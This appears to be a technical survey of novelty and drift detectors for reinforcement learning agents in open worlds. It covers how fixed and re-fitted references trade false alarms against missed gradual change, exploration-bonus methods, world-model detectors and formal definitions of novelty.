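# Novelty detectors that adapt to gradual change in open worlds

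## Novelty detectors and the reference they compare against

A novelty detector scores how much a situation differs from past experience and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Factories run such detectors on their machines. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence attach them to agents, meaning systems that choose their own actions, so that an agent can stop or call for help when its surroundings no longer resemble those it was prepared for. Every detector compares the present with some record of the past, which becomes outdated as conditions change. If engineers never update the record, false alarms become more frequent. Regular updates reduce false alarms, but the detector may then miss an important change that happens slowly. This tradeoff is hardest to avoid in an open world, an environment such as a city street that can produce situations the system's designers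 neither listed nor sampled in training.

### The agent and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring what it does. At each step, a delivery robot, for example, is in some *state* (where it is, how much charge it has left, what its cameras pick up), takes an *action* (drive on, slow down, turn), and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write as $\langle S, A, T, r, H \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T$ the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, $r$ the reward function, and $H$ the number of steps over which the agent plans. The model doesn't include where $r$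 came from, but in practice a person wrote it with particular situations in mind.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for those and tests it there. When deployed, the robot meets lava, and because Alice's reward contains no penalty for lava, it drives in. Her *designed reward*, the function the agent has, worked on every terrain she had considered. On lava, it differed from her *intended reward*, the function that would express what she wants in every situation.

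Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the designed reward as an observation about the intended one. They assume that a designer picks the reward weights $\tilde w$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi)$, where $w^*$ are the intended weights, $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each feature (grass, dirt, target, lava) the resulting behaviour encounters in the training world, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is at choosing weights. If the training world contains no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The intended lava penalty is therefore multiplied by zero, and the designed reward gives no evidence about its size.

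So the designed reward is informative near the conditions its designers had in mind but may be worthless as evidence far from them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives a more realistic example than the lava one, a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward for clear weather. An agent that is warned it is leaving the tested conditions can defer, halt or switch to a fallback controller (*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

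### Reference, score and threshold

A novelty detector has three parts. The *reference* is past data, or a model of that data, that represents normal experience. The *score* measures how far a new situation is from the reference, and the *threshold* is the score above which the alarm sounds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors for reinforcement learning agents, all with these three parts. Each detector takes its reference from thirty normal runs, scores every step, and sounds an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on clean data.

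The eight detectors differ in their scores. One of the simplest scores is the Mahalanobis distance, $(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, which measures how far a reading $x$ lies from the reference mean $\mu$, using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to adjust for how much normal readings vary in each direction. Another detector learns to predict the next state from the present state and action, and uses its prediction error as the score. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, combine both ideas to monitor a robotic crane by camera, with ten anomaly-free runs as the reference. They add that runs from an earlier date can be used only if the crane's dynamics have not changed since.

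The simplest case has one feature, $x$, which measures how crowded the pavement around the delivery robot is, on a scale chosen so that the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is $|x|$ and the threshold is 3. For a normal distribution, NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the chance of a reading beyond three standard deviations as 0.00135 on each side, or 0.0027 in total. That is about 27 alarms in 10,000 steps, or one about every six minutes if the robot takes one reading a second. These are *false alarms*, alarms that sound when nothing relevant to the task has changed.

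The threshold of three standard deviations is a convention. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and the NIST handbook calls the customary risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary". The figure of 27 false alarms in 10,000 steps also assumes that readings follow a normal distribution. Crowding is measured by counting people, and counts tend to be skewed. For a Poisson count with a mean of 0.8, the handbook gives a 0.009 chance of passing the upper limit, which would be about 90 alarms in 10,000 steps. A change can also occur without raising an alarm. In one of the handbook's examples, thirty readings all fall inside the limits, but the first 25 are above the centre line and the last five are below it. Something has probably changed, but a detector that scores readings one at a time can't detect it because no single reading is unusual.

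### Kinds of drift

*Drift* is change over time in the distribution that produces the agent's situations. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, classify it by its timing. In sudden drift, one distribution abruptly replaces another. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of consumer behaviour changing with the COVID-19 pandemic. In recurring drift, an old distribution returns, as happens with the seasons.

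Specialists distinguish two forms of slow change. In gradual drift, in the strict sense, old and new situations alternate for a while and the new ones become more frequent. In incremental drift, the distribution itself moves through intermediate stages. Khan and Sadaoui note that some researchers count incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift, and this broader sense of *gradual* is convenient for discussing detectors. The difference still matters in some cases, because the first new situation may stand out when old and new alternate, whereas incremental drift may never produce a reading that looks odd compared with recent ones.

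Detectors take longer to notice gradual change than sudden change, even when their reference never changes. Mittag and colleagues tested this on a simulated moon lander by stretching the craft's movement at each step, either by the full amount at once or along a ramp of 200 steps. The quickest detector raised its alarm an average of 27 steps after the sudden change and 81 steps after the start of the ramp. The detector that best separated faulty steps from clean ones averaged 297 steps in the sudden case and 326 on the ramp. Only 334 steps were available, and runs without an alarm count as 334, so this detector can seldom have raised an alarm on the ramp. Its threshold was set cautiously, at the highest score in a set of clean data. One simulator and one trained lander are limited evidence for the exact figures, but the longer delay on the ramp is unsurprising because a craft at the start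 of the ramp flies almost exactly like a sound one.

In classification, where a model predicts a label $y$ from inputs $X$, researchers also distinguish types of drift by what changes. *Virtual drift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, while *real drift* is a change in how the label depends on the inputs, $P(y \mid X)$. Khan and Sadaoui illustrate virtual drift with a weather model that was trained on autumn data and starts to receive winter data. Their example of real drift is a diagnostic model used after a new strain of illness has changed which diseases the same symptoms indicate.

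A similar point applies to agents, with the reward's worth as a guide taking the place of the label. Snow changes nearly everything the delivery robot's cameras record, but a reward for delivering parcels may remain as good a guide as it was in summer. A *reward-relevant shift* is a change in the robot's situations that widens the gap between the designed reward and the intended one. It can change the camera images much less than the first snowfall does.

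*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) presents a detector intended to respond only to changes that matter. In one example, a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, so the detector should ignore new colours but react to denser obstacles. It does this by using the costs that the robot incurs. That is sensible where the costs measure what people care about, but it would not help if they came from a designed reward that had become misleading, because the reward would stay high even when the robot behaved badly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) observes that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data. For a reward, the labels would be people's judgements of how well the robot is behaving, which a robot alone on its round does not have.

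### The dilemma

Suppose the delivery robot's designers tested its reward in June, on quiet residential streets. The reward goes up for each parcel delivered, down a little for each minute, and down a lot if the robot touches anyone. On those pavements, hurrying without touching anyone is just what the designers want. The detector uses the June data as its reference, and because the engineers don't update it, it is a *fixed reference*.

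In November, dusk falls in the afternoon and wet leaves cover the kerbs, so the detector alarms for hours. In the one-feature example, if the true mean of the feature moves from 0 to 1 while the reference stays fixed, the expected number of alarms in 10,000 steps rises from 27 to about 228. At a mean of 2 it is about 1,587, and at 3 half of the readings set off the alarm. People stop paying attention to the alarms well before that. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) describes this alarm fatigue, in which operators miss alarms, ignore them or respond late.

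Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots*, tested anomaly detection on a platform that hangs from four motor-driven cables. Their detector reads the motors' torque and should raise an alarm when a fan blows on the platform. Over 14 tests, a detector with a fixed reference was correctly silent for an average of 53.8 percent of the calm time. In one test the fan never came on, and the fixed detector was silent for only 15.1 percent of the time. The torque readings drifted from their starting values even in a laboratory at a steady temperature, where conditions vary less than they do outdoors.

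The obvious remedy is *re-fitting*, which means updating the reference, the threshold or both with data from after deployment. Garrido and colleagues re-fitted their detector whenever the score came near the threshold without crossing it, and correct silence rose to 95.4 percent on average and to 100 percent in the test without wind. The detector caught every gust with or without re-fitting. But the fan's gusts were sudden, and in none of the tests did the wind build up slowly over hours, so the results don't show how the re-fitted detector would respond to a gradual disturbance.

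The delivery robot's engineers now re-fit the reference once a month, and the autumn alarms stop. A full year of data would also have dealt with the seasons, if the designers could have waited a year and tested the reward throughout, but it would not have dealt with changes that don't recur. Over the next three years, cafés put tables out along the route, a school expands, and a home for elderly people opens. The pavement gets narrower and more crowded, and more of the people on it walk slowly. The robot still touches nobody, but it hurries through gaps, and people step into the road to let it by. The designers set no penalty for this because it hardly happened in the June streets. Each month is only slightly more crowded than the last, so the new readings fall within the latest re-fitted reference and the detector never raises an alarm. This is *absorption*, in which a real change enters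 the reference before it has caused a distinct alarm.

The reference records the conditions in which people tested the reward, and it also describes what is ordinary. On the day of deployment, one set of data does both. Once ordinary conditions change, it no longer can, and re-fitting updates the description of what is ordinary but loses the record of the tested conditions. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that, after a change of regime, a system should suspend its anomaly decisions and retrain on data representative of the new normal conditions. That is reasonable advice for an industrial process, but it assumes that somebody has already judged the new conditions to be normal, which is the difficult part when a reward is involved.

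Keeping the old reference is also risky, because it can lead to missed faults as well as false alarms. In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) studied 45 ship motors using a detector designed to catch temperatures above a model's prediction. In one motor, the readings settled about 7 degrees below the prediction. The researchers traced such shifts to maintenance that had modified the cooling. A motor in that condition can overheat by several degrees before its readings rise above the prediction, an effect they call blinding.

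They distinguish faults from drift by the size and duration of the change. An overheating fault causes a large temperature rise within a few hours, while a change counts as drift only if it is smaller and lasts for more than a day. This rule suits motors because engineers know roughly how fast a winding overheats. But nobody knows how fast a street becomes one where hurrying past people is wrong, and under a similar rule, a detector would treat three years of slow crowding as drift and adapt to it.

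## Why nearly every state looks new in an open world

The delivery robot's alarms went off in autumn because the light and the pavements on its route had changed. An open world also sets off alarms when the world has not changed, since it hardly ever produces the same situation twice. Video games that build their own levels are convenient for studying this, because the experimenter controls the program that builds the levels and so knows whether the world has changed or has only produced another example of the same kind.

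### Levels from a seed

*Procedural generation* means using an algorithm to create game content. A number called the *seed* determines all the algorithm's random choices, so a new seed gives a new level, and reusing that seed recreates it. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used this technique for Procgen, a set of 16 games in which the algorithm decides each level's layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. Agents trained on small sets of levels did much worse on levels they had not seen. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap.

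*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game with more than 50 generated levels, into a test for reinforcement learning. The agent sees a map of 21 rows and 79 columns, and each of the 1,659 cells shows one of 5,991 possible symbols. Even if every cell could hold only wall or floor, there would be $2^{1659}$ maps, or about $10^{499}$. Most of those would not be legal dungeons, but there are still far too many legal ones for an agent to see the same one twice. Küttler and colleagues changed the seed after every *episode* (one game from start to finish) and call it "extremely unlikely" that an agent will visit exactly the same state twice in its lifetime.

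The simplest novelty score, which is based on visit counts, fails when nearly every state is new. The score is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$. Researchers mostly use such scores as *exploration bonuses*, which they add to the reward so that the agent seeks out places it seldom visits. An exploration bonus is a novelty detector without the threshold, so the research on bonuses also bears on which scores work in generated worlds. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measure where agents go and how much reward they earn, and an agent can explore badly for reasons other than a poor score.

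In a maze that stays the same, $N(s)$ grows and the score falls. In NetHack, $N(s)$ is 1 at almost every step, so any threshold low enough to flag one state flags nearly all of them. Irrelevant details can also make every state unique. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera records trees moving outside the window, a clock and a television, none of which matter to its tasks. In MiniHack, a collection of small tasks built on NetHack, a time counter in the observations alone made a count-based method fail completely.

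### A new sample or a changed generator

Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution of levels that a generator produces with settings $\theta$. A new seed gives a new sample from $P_\theta$. Changing the settings or the game's rules changes the generator, so later levels come from a different distribution, $P_{\theta'}$. For the delivery robot, an unfamiliar side street with the usual number of people is a new sample from the same distribution, while the growing crowds across the whole district are a change in the distribution.

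Most new samples are harmless to a designed reward, because the designers tested the reward on other samples from the same distribution. A very rare sample can still be dangerous if nothing like it came up in testing. A changed generator deserves more suspicion because it can make rare samples common, as happened with people stepping into the road to let the robot by.

A detector usually needs many samples to tell whether the generator has changed. Procgen has an easy and a hard setting, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that these are two distributions of levels, each containing levels of widely varying difficulty. An agent that meets a difficult level may be playing on either setting. Suppose that difficulty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the easy setting, and that the hard setting moves the mean to 0.5. A detector that scores levels singly with a threshold of 3 would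 raise an alarm on about 0.6 percent of hard levels and 0.3 percent of easy ones, which is too small a difference to be useful. The average of 36 levels has a standard deviation of only 1/6, so the same shift equals three standard deviations.

### What counts can and cannot separate

Exact visit counts cannot distinguish a fresh level from the old generator from a fresh level from a new one, since neither has been visited before. The usual fix is to count something simpler than the full state.

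*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) tried this in a MiniHack task where the agent crosses a series of rooms, dies if it touches the lava walls, and earns a reward only at the goal. The study counted visits using only the agent's coordinates. A *global* count covered all of training, while an *episodic* count restarted from zero each episode and gave a bonus for the first visit to each spot. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, though for some averages the individual runs differed widely.

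| Number of different maps | Global count | Episodic count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A global count of coordinates fails here because, after enough maps, the agent has stood at every coordinate, so even a map it has never seen looks familiar. An exact count of full states has the opposite problem, since every state looks new no matter how long the agent explores.

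Henaff and colleagues then counted the messages the game prints, such as the one saying that a door has opened. With unlimited maps, the global count now earned 0.99 and the episodic count 0.59. They explain that a global bonus works when the feature values worth reaching are the same from map to map. An opened door means progress on every map, whereas a given pair of coordinates may be next to the goal on one map and in a dead end on another.

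A detector's designers can use the same idea. If a feature behaves similarly across all samples from one generator, unusual values of that feature are a sign that the generator has changed. But the designers have to pick the feature in advance, and a detector that monitors only door messages will miss changes in anything else.

The episodic count has a different weakness. Its reference is empty at the start of each episode, so it can't register a change between episodes. In another of the tests, the agent had to search several corridors on a single fixed map. With the episodic count it scored only 0.10, because a dead end looked just as new on every attempt. With the global count it scored 0.96. Multiplying the two counts gave scores between 0.83 and 0.99 on all four tasks where Henaff and colleagues tried the combination.

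Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, measured the effect of procedural generation. They trained agents with bonuses but no task reward in a ten-room maze from MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds. An agent with a count-based bonus reached the ninth room when the maze stayed the same, but only the fourth when every episode had a new maze. Raileanu and Rocktäschel had expected this because an agent is likely to treat two states as different even when they differ only in something like wall texture, and the bonus can't guide the agent if most states count as novel.

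The RIDE bonus measures how much an action changes a learned description of the state, and agents using it reached all the rooms in both conditions. RIDE still divides by an episodic count, however, as otherwise an agent could collect the bonus by going back and forth. Zhang, Xu and colleagues rely on episodic counts too. Their method, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD*, describe in full, pays a bonus for stepping from a familiar state $s_t$ into a novel one:

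$$r^i = \max[\text{novelty}(s_{t+1}) - \alpha\,\text{novelty}(s_t),\ 0]\cdot \mathbb{I}[N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the last term is 1 on the first visit in the episode and 0 afterwards. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* reports that both RIDE and NovelD fail without their episodic counts. The MiniHack time counter also made NovelD fail, because once every observation is unique, the last term is always 1 and has no effect.

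### Distance, density and prediction error

A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from a new state to the closest states in memory. In principle it can tell a new sample from a changed generator, because a new level made of familiar parts should lie close to old ones. But the result depends on how distance is measured. A distance based on pixels increases when wall textures change, even if the rules stay the same, and misses a key that stops working but looks the same. Henaff and colleagues tried an episodic nearest-neighbour bonus and found that it worked poorly. Küttler and colleagues expect that comparing shrunken images of states, which had worked in earlier games, will probably fail in NetHack.

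A density model estimates how probable a state is under past experience. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) describes how researchers turn such estimates into *pseudo-counts*, which can be above zero for a state the agent has never visited if it resembles states the agent has visited. This is closer to what a detector needs, because a model that has learned the generator's full variety will assign a high probability to a new level from that generator and a lower one to levels from a changed generator. Learning that variety may take a great many levels, judging by the 10,000 that some Procgen agents needed.

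Prediction error is the gap between the expected next state and the actual one. Levels from one generator share their rules, so a predictor that has learned that keys open doors should do well on a new level and badly once the keys stop working. Prediction error is therefore a good score for detecting changes in rules, but a weaker one for changes in frequency. If a generator begins to place twice as many doors, each door still opens as before and the error may hardly rise. The crowding on the robot's pavements is mostly a change in frequency, since there are more people but they walk much as they always did.

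Randomness also inflates prediction error. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a television showing static because it can never predict the next frame. Raileanu and Rocktäschel put a ball in a MiniGrid maze that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a certain action. The agent that received a bonus for prediction error kept returning to the ball, and its performance dropped.

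### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues designed *random network distillation* (RND) to keep the convenience of prediction error without the attraction to noise. It works as follows.

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. This *target* network $f$ turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers.
2. Create another network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, and train it to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects.
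3. Score each new observation by the predictor's squared error, $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$.
4. Train the predictor on the new observation as well.

The target's output depends only on the observation, so the predictor always has a right answer to learn, even though the numbers themselves are meaningless. The predictor gets close to that answer only for observations like those it trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the lower its error on unseen images of that digit.

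The fourth step makes RND an adaptive detector. The predictor's weights are its reference, and every observation re-fits them. In NovelD, which uses RND as its novelty measure, Zhang and colleagues update the predictor once immediately after computing each score, so that the score will be lower when the agent returns. If each visit removed 1 percent of the predictor's error on a state, the squared error would fall to 13 percent of its first value after 100 visits and below 1 percent after 230. Real networks are less regular, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the RND score has no well-defined rate of fading because the rate depends on how the network happens to learn.

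RND also adapts through normalization, which is easier to overlook. Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each observation and divide by a running standard deviation before passing it to either network. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread. If a camera's pictures slowly got darker, the running mean would fall too.

All this fading is intended for exploration, where an agent should stop returning to a room it has already explored thoroughly. But it also means a safety monitor can stop flagging a change simply because the change persists. An engineer could prevent that by freezing the predictor and the running averages at deployment, but RND would then be a detector with a fixed reference, and the false alarms would return.

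What RND learns does carry over from one generated level to the next. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the NovelD work, shares one pair of networks across all levels, so a red key is partly familiar if the previous level had a blue one. With the episodic restriction added, its method solved the 12 hardest MiniGrid tasks in its comparison, while plain RND solved two. In the ten-room maze of Raileanu and Rocktäschel, plain RND reached the ninth room when the maze was fixed and the third when it was not. After training on generated mazes, its predictor had also learned something about everything, so the bonus no longer singled out the events that mattered. It averaged 0.0032 for opening a door, 0.0031 for turning and 0.0026 for moving forward.

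### NovGrid

To test detectors on changed generators, researchers need worlds they can alter on purpose. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for this, built on MiniGrid and partly funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the SAIL-ON program. The user chooses an episode, and from then on the tool builds the world by different rules. It comes with 11 ready-made changes. Some affect objects, such as making lava harmless or making a door open with the blue key instead of the yellow one. Others affect actions, such as making the agent move two squares at a time.

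Balloch and colleagues also sort changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer (the door now needs two keys), a *shortcut* makes it shorter (the door no longer needs a key), and a *delta* leaves it the same (the door needs a different key). To demonstrate the tool, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent for 500,000 steps and then switched the key. The agent's reward collapsed, and after about 300,000 more steps it levelled off at 0.8, lower than before the switch.

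NovGrid assumes that observations and actions keep the same format after a change, and that the agent's mission, and therefore its task reward, stays the same. Balloch and colleagues accept that goals change in the real world but leave that to future work. The second assumption is more restrictive than it first appears for a designed reward, because how well a reward function expresses its designers' wishes can change even when the function doesn't, as happened with the delivery robot over three years. In NovGrid, reaching the goal is right before and after every change, so the tool can show whether an agent still earns its reward, but it can't represent a reward that no longer matches what the designers want.

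### A detector built on a world model

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful attempts to find changed generators without hand-set thresholds. Its detector uses a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what the agent will see next. At each step, the model combines a summary of the past, $h_t$, with the current image, $x_t$, to form an internal description of the situation, $z_t$. It can also predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before it receives the image.

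The score is the gap between the description with the image and the guess without it. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The detector stays silent as long as

$$KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)] \le KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)] - KL[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)],$$

where $h_0$ is an empty history. The left side is the surprise that the image causes to a model that knows the past. The right side is how much better the model does with the image alone than with nothing at all. In a familiar world the history predicts well, so the left side is small. After a change the surprise grows, while the image, which the model can no longer interpret properly, tends to help less. If the right side falls below zero the alarm always sounds, because the left side can't be negative.

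The method thus recomputes the limit on the surprise at every step, and nobody has to tune it. This helps in an open world, where choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large the unexpected changes will be. But the mathematical guarantee assumes a perfectly trained model, and Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the properties of KL divergence can sometimes break the inequality even when the world has not changed.

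They tested the detector in MiniGrid with changes from NovGrid, in four Atari games, and in four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, including a walker and a humanoid. Each agent trained in the normal version, then played 300 episodes in each altered one without further training. They compared the detector with RIQN, an earlier detector that adds up the errors of several prediction models, and PP-MARE, a simpler method of their own that compares predicted with reconstructed images. Both need tuned thresholds.

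The new detector's false alarm rate was at most 0.01 in every unaltered world. RIQN's was between 0.17 and 0.43 in the Atari games and 0.52 in MiniGrid, while PP-MARE's was at most 0.04.

Detection was more mixed. In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the detector reacted almost immediately when the cars became invisible, turned black or froze. In Kangaroo, it took 9.9 steps on average to detect that the player had jumped to another floor, compared with 85 for PP-MARE and 166 for RIQN. But it took 53 steps to detect that a boxer had lost the use of one arm, while PP-MARE took 23. On the four-legged robot with stiffer joints, it took 90 to 113 steps, and its scores separated altered from normal steps no better than chance. RIQN was often faster on the simulated bodies but raised many more false alarms.

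The detector also raised alarms about things that had not changed. In one MiniGrid test, the agent had always walked from left to right, so it had never seen the back of the door. When it did, the detector flagged the door as a novelty. Its accuracy in that test was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 when Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides of the map. An agent's reference depends on where it usually goes, so places it has never visited can look new even when the world has not changed.

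Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelty as a sudden and permanent change, and they designed their tests to match. The test closest to gradual change is a version of the submarine game SeaQuest in which gravity begins to grow stronger. The detector took 46 steps to detect this, compared with almost none when the player suddenly had unlimited oxygen. Two changes in one game are too few to establish a rule, but the slower detection is consistent with the longer delays that Mittag and colleagues measured on their ramp.

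The world model stayed frozen in all of these tests, so it was a fixed reference. It would probably behave very differently if it were re-fitted, because training also minimises the surprise on the left side of the inequality, among other quantities. Continued training on recent experience would therefore train the model to produce lower alarm scores.

### When the generator itself keeps moving

Some of the novelty in an open world would appear even if the generator were fixed. A robot on a street would still meet a new arrangement of people every minute. The rest comes from drift, as when shops open or the population gets older. With enough data, a density model can learn the variety of a fixed generator, but if the generator drifts, part of what the model has learned is always out of date.

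The common benchmarks change their generators abruptly. NovGrid switches rules between episodes. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) describes a sequence of six Procgen games, including Climber, Dodgeball and Starpilot, that an agent has to learn in turn. At each switch, the images, dynamics and reward function change together, so only a very poor detector would miss it.

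A slow version would be easy to build. It could start with Procgen's easy setting and each week draw one more level in every hundred from the hard setting, until all the levels are hard after about two years. If the whole change is half a standard deviation, as above, each week moves the average by 0.005 standard deviations. A detector that compares current levels with the original easy ones would eventually need only 36 levels to detect the change at three standard errors, while one that compares this week with last week would need about 360,000.

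Much of the research on open worlds also leaves out slow movement of this kind. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes the real world as an open environment full of unknowns, which agents should find and learn without help from engineers. It treats as novel the things an agent has never seen, or familiar things in unlikely places, such as a deer in a crowded city street. It sets aside gradual and other shifts in the data because, it says, a large literature already deals with them. This excludes the crowding on the delivery robot's route, where every person on the pavement is an ordinary pedestrian in an ordinary place.

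## Formal definitions of novelty and the gradual change they miss

One of the broadest definitions of novelty excludes any change that is slow enough, however far it goes. It is the main definition in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz et al., 2021), which came out of SAIL-ON, the DARPA program on how AI systems cope with novelty. The paper sets out a framework for stating exactly what counts as novel in a given task. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a 2024 book edited by Boult and Scheirer, applies the framework to problems ranging from image recognition to Monopoly.

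### World, observation and agent

Boult and colleagues distinguish three kinds of state. The *world state* $w_t$ describes everything relevant to the task at time $t$, whether or not the agent can sense it. The *observation* $x_t = P(w_t)$ is what reaches the agent, where $P$ represents the agent's sensors and any processing outside the agent. The *agent state* $s_t$ is internal. At each step, the agent combines the new observation with its previous state to produce a new state and an action.

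The *record* $E_t$, which they call the experience tensor, lists every world state the agent has been through up to time $t$. Only an *oracle*, an imagined observer with full access to the world, could read it, so it is not the agent's memory.

*Dissimilarity*, $D$, is a number, zero or higher, for how much two states differ as far as the task is concerned. It need not be a distance in the mathematical sense, and two different states can have zero dissimilarity if the task treats them alike. A state $\check w$ is a *world novelty* at time $t$ if

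$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, \check w; E_{t-1}) > \delta_w.$$

In words, even the most similar recorded state differs from $\check w$ by more than the threshold $\delta_w$. An *observation novelty* meets the same condition, but with a dissimilarity measure for observations and its own threshold. An *agent novelty* occurs when the agent can't match an observation to any of its internal states, or enters a state reserved for novel inputs.

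The record has to end at $t-1$. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a preprint of the same work by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), extends it to $t$. The record would then already contain the state being tested, and since a state doesn't differ from itself, nothing could ever be novel.

Harm enters separately, through *regret*. This is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action in the same situation:

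$$R(x_t, a_t) = \ell(x_t, a_t) - \ell(x_t, a_t^*).$$

World regret uses the whole world state, while observation regret uses only what the agent could observe. An agent can only estimate its regret, because even the best decision on limited data sometimes turns out badly. Whether a state is novel does not depend on regret, so a novel state can be harmless and a familiar one can be disastrous.

### What changed performance in CartPole

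Boult and colleagues tried their definitions on CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The world state includes gravity (9.8), the pole's length, the strength of each push (10) and any steady sideways force on the cart (normally 0). The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

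Their agent did not learn. Before each push, it simulated both options using the normal values for gravity and the other physical parameters, and chose the one that would leave the pole closer to upright. The researchers then changed the world without telling the agent. Sizeable changes in gravity or push strength did not reduce its performance. It failed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole out of bounds. A sideways force did reduce performance, more so as the force grew stronger.

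Their explanation is that a sideways force changes which push is right. If the cart is being forced to the right, the agent should probably push left. A wrong value for push strength presumably seldom changes which of the two pushes is better. CartPole may therefore make the agent look better than a harder control task would. A robot that also had to choose how hard to push would have more need of the correct value.

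Boult and colleagues' dissimilarity scores did not distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one. To compare two worlds, they started both from the same observed state, applied the same action, and squared the difference between the observations that followed. They averaged this over the states the agent encountered. The score rose both when they changed the push strength and when they added a sideways force.

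### Managed, ignored, imperceptible and nuisance novelty

Combining the three kinds of novelty with regret gives a set of further types, four of which matter most for slow change.

- *Managed novelty* has little effect on performance. The stronger push in CartPole is an example.
- *Ignored novelty* is present in the world or in the observations, but the agent doesn't register it. An agent with no internal state for novelty would ignore a sudden sideways force even as the pole fell.
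- *Imperceptible novelty* changes the world without producing a novel observation. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021), in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, give the example of a change in the microscopic composition of the paper, which a camera can't capture.
- *Nuisance novelty* is a change for which world regret and observation regret clearly disagree. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, give the example of a cart that changes colour. Their agent receives only positions and velocities, so it can't see the new colour and balances the pole as before. If the scoring also penalises it for missing the change, world regret is high although nothing has gone wrong with the balancing.

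The 2022 paper argues that the original model is imprecise and ignores uncertainty. It proposes a statistical test for nuisance novelty, which requires the agent's regret to be within two standard deviations of its normal mean and world regret to be more than two standard deviations from its own normal mean.

One change can have several labels. If the agent fails to notice the stronger push, the novelty is both managed and ignored. Boult and colleagues tabulate the combinations and label a state "no novelty" if it is novel in none of the three senses, even if both kinds of regret are high. A slow change can get this label.

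### A chain of small steps

The argument for this is an inference from the definition and not a result that Boult and colleagues state. Suppose that each world state differs from the one before it by no more than $\delta_w$. When $w_t$ arrives, $w_{t-1}$ is already in the record, so

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, w_t) \le D_w(w_{t-1}, w_t) \le \delta_w.$$

The new state is therefore not novel. It becomes part of the record, and the same reasoning applies to the next state. The argument sets no limit on how far the last state can be from the first.

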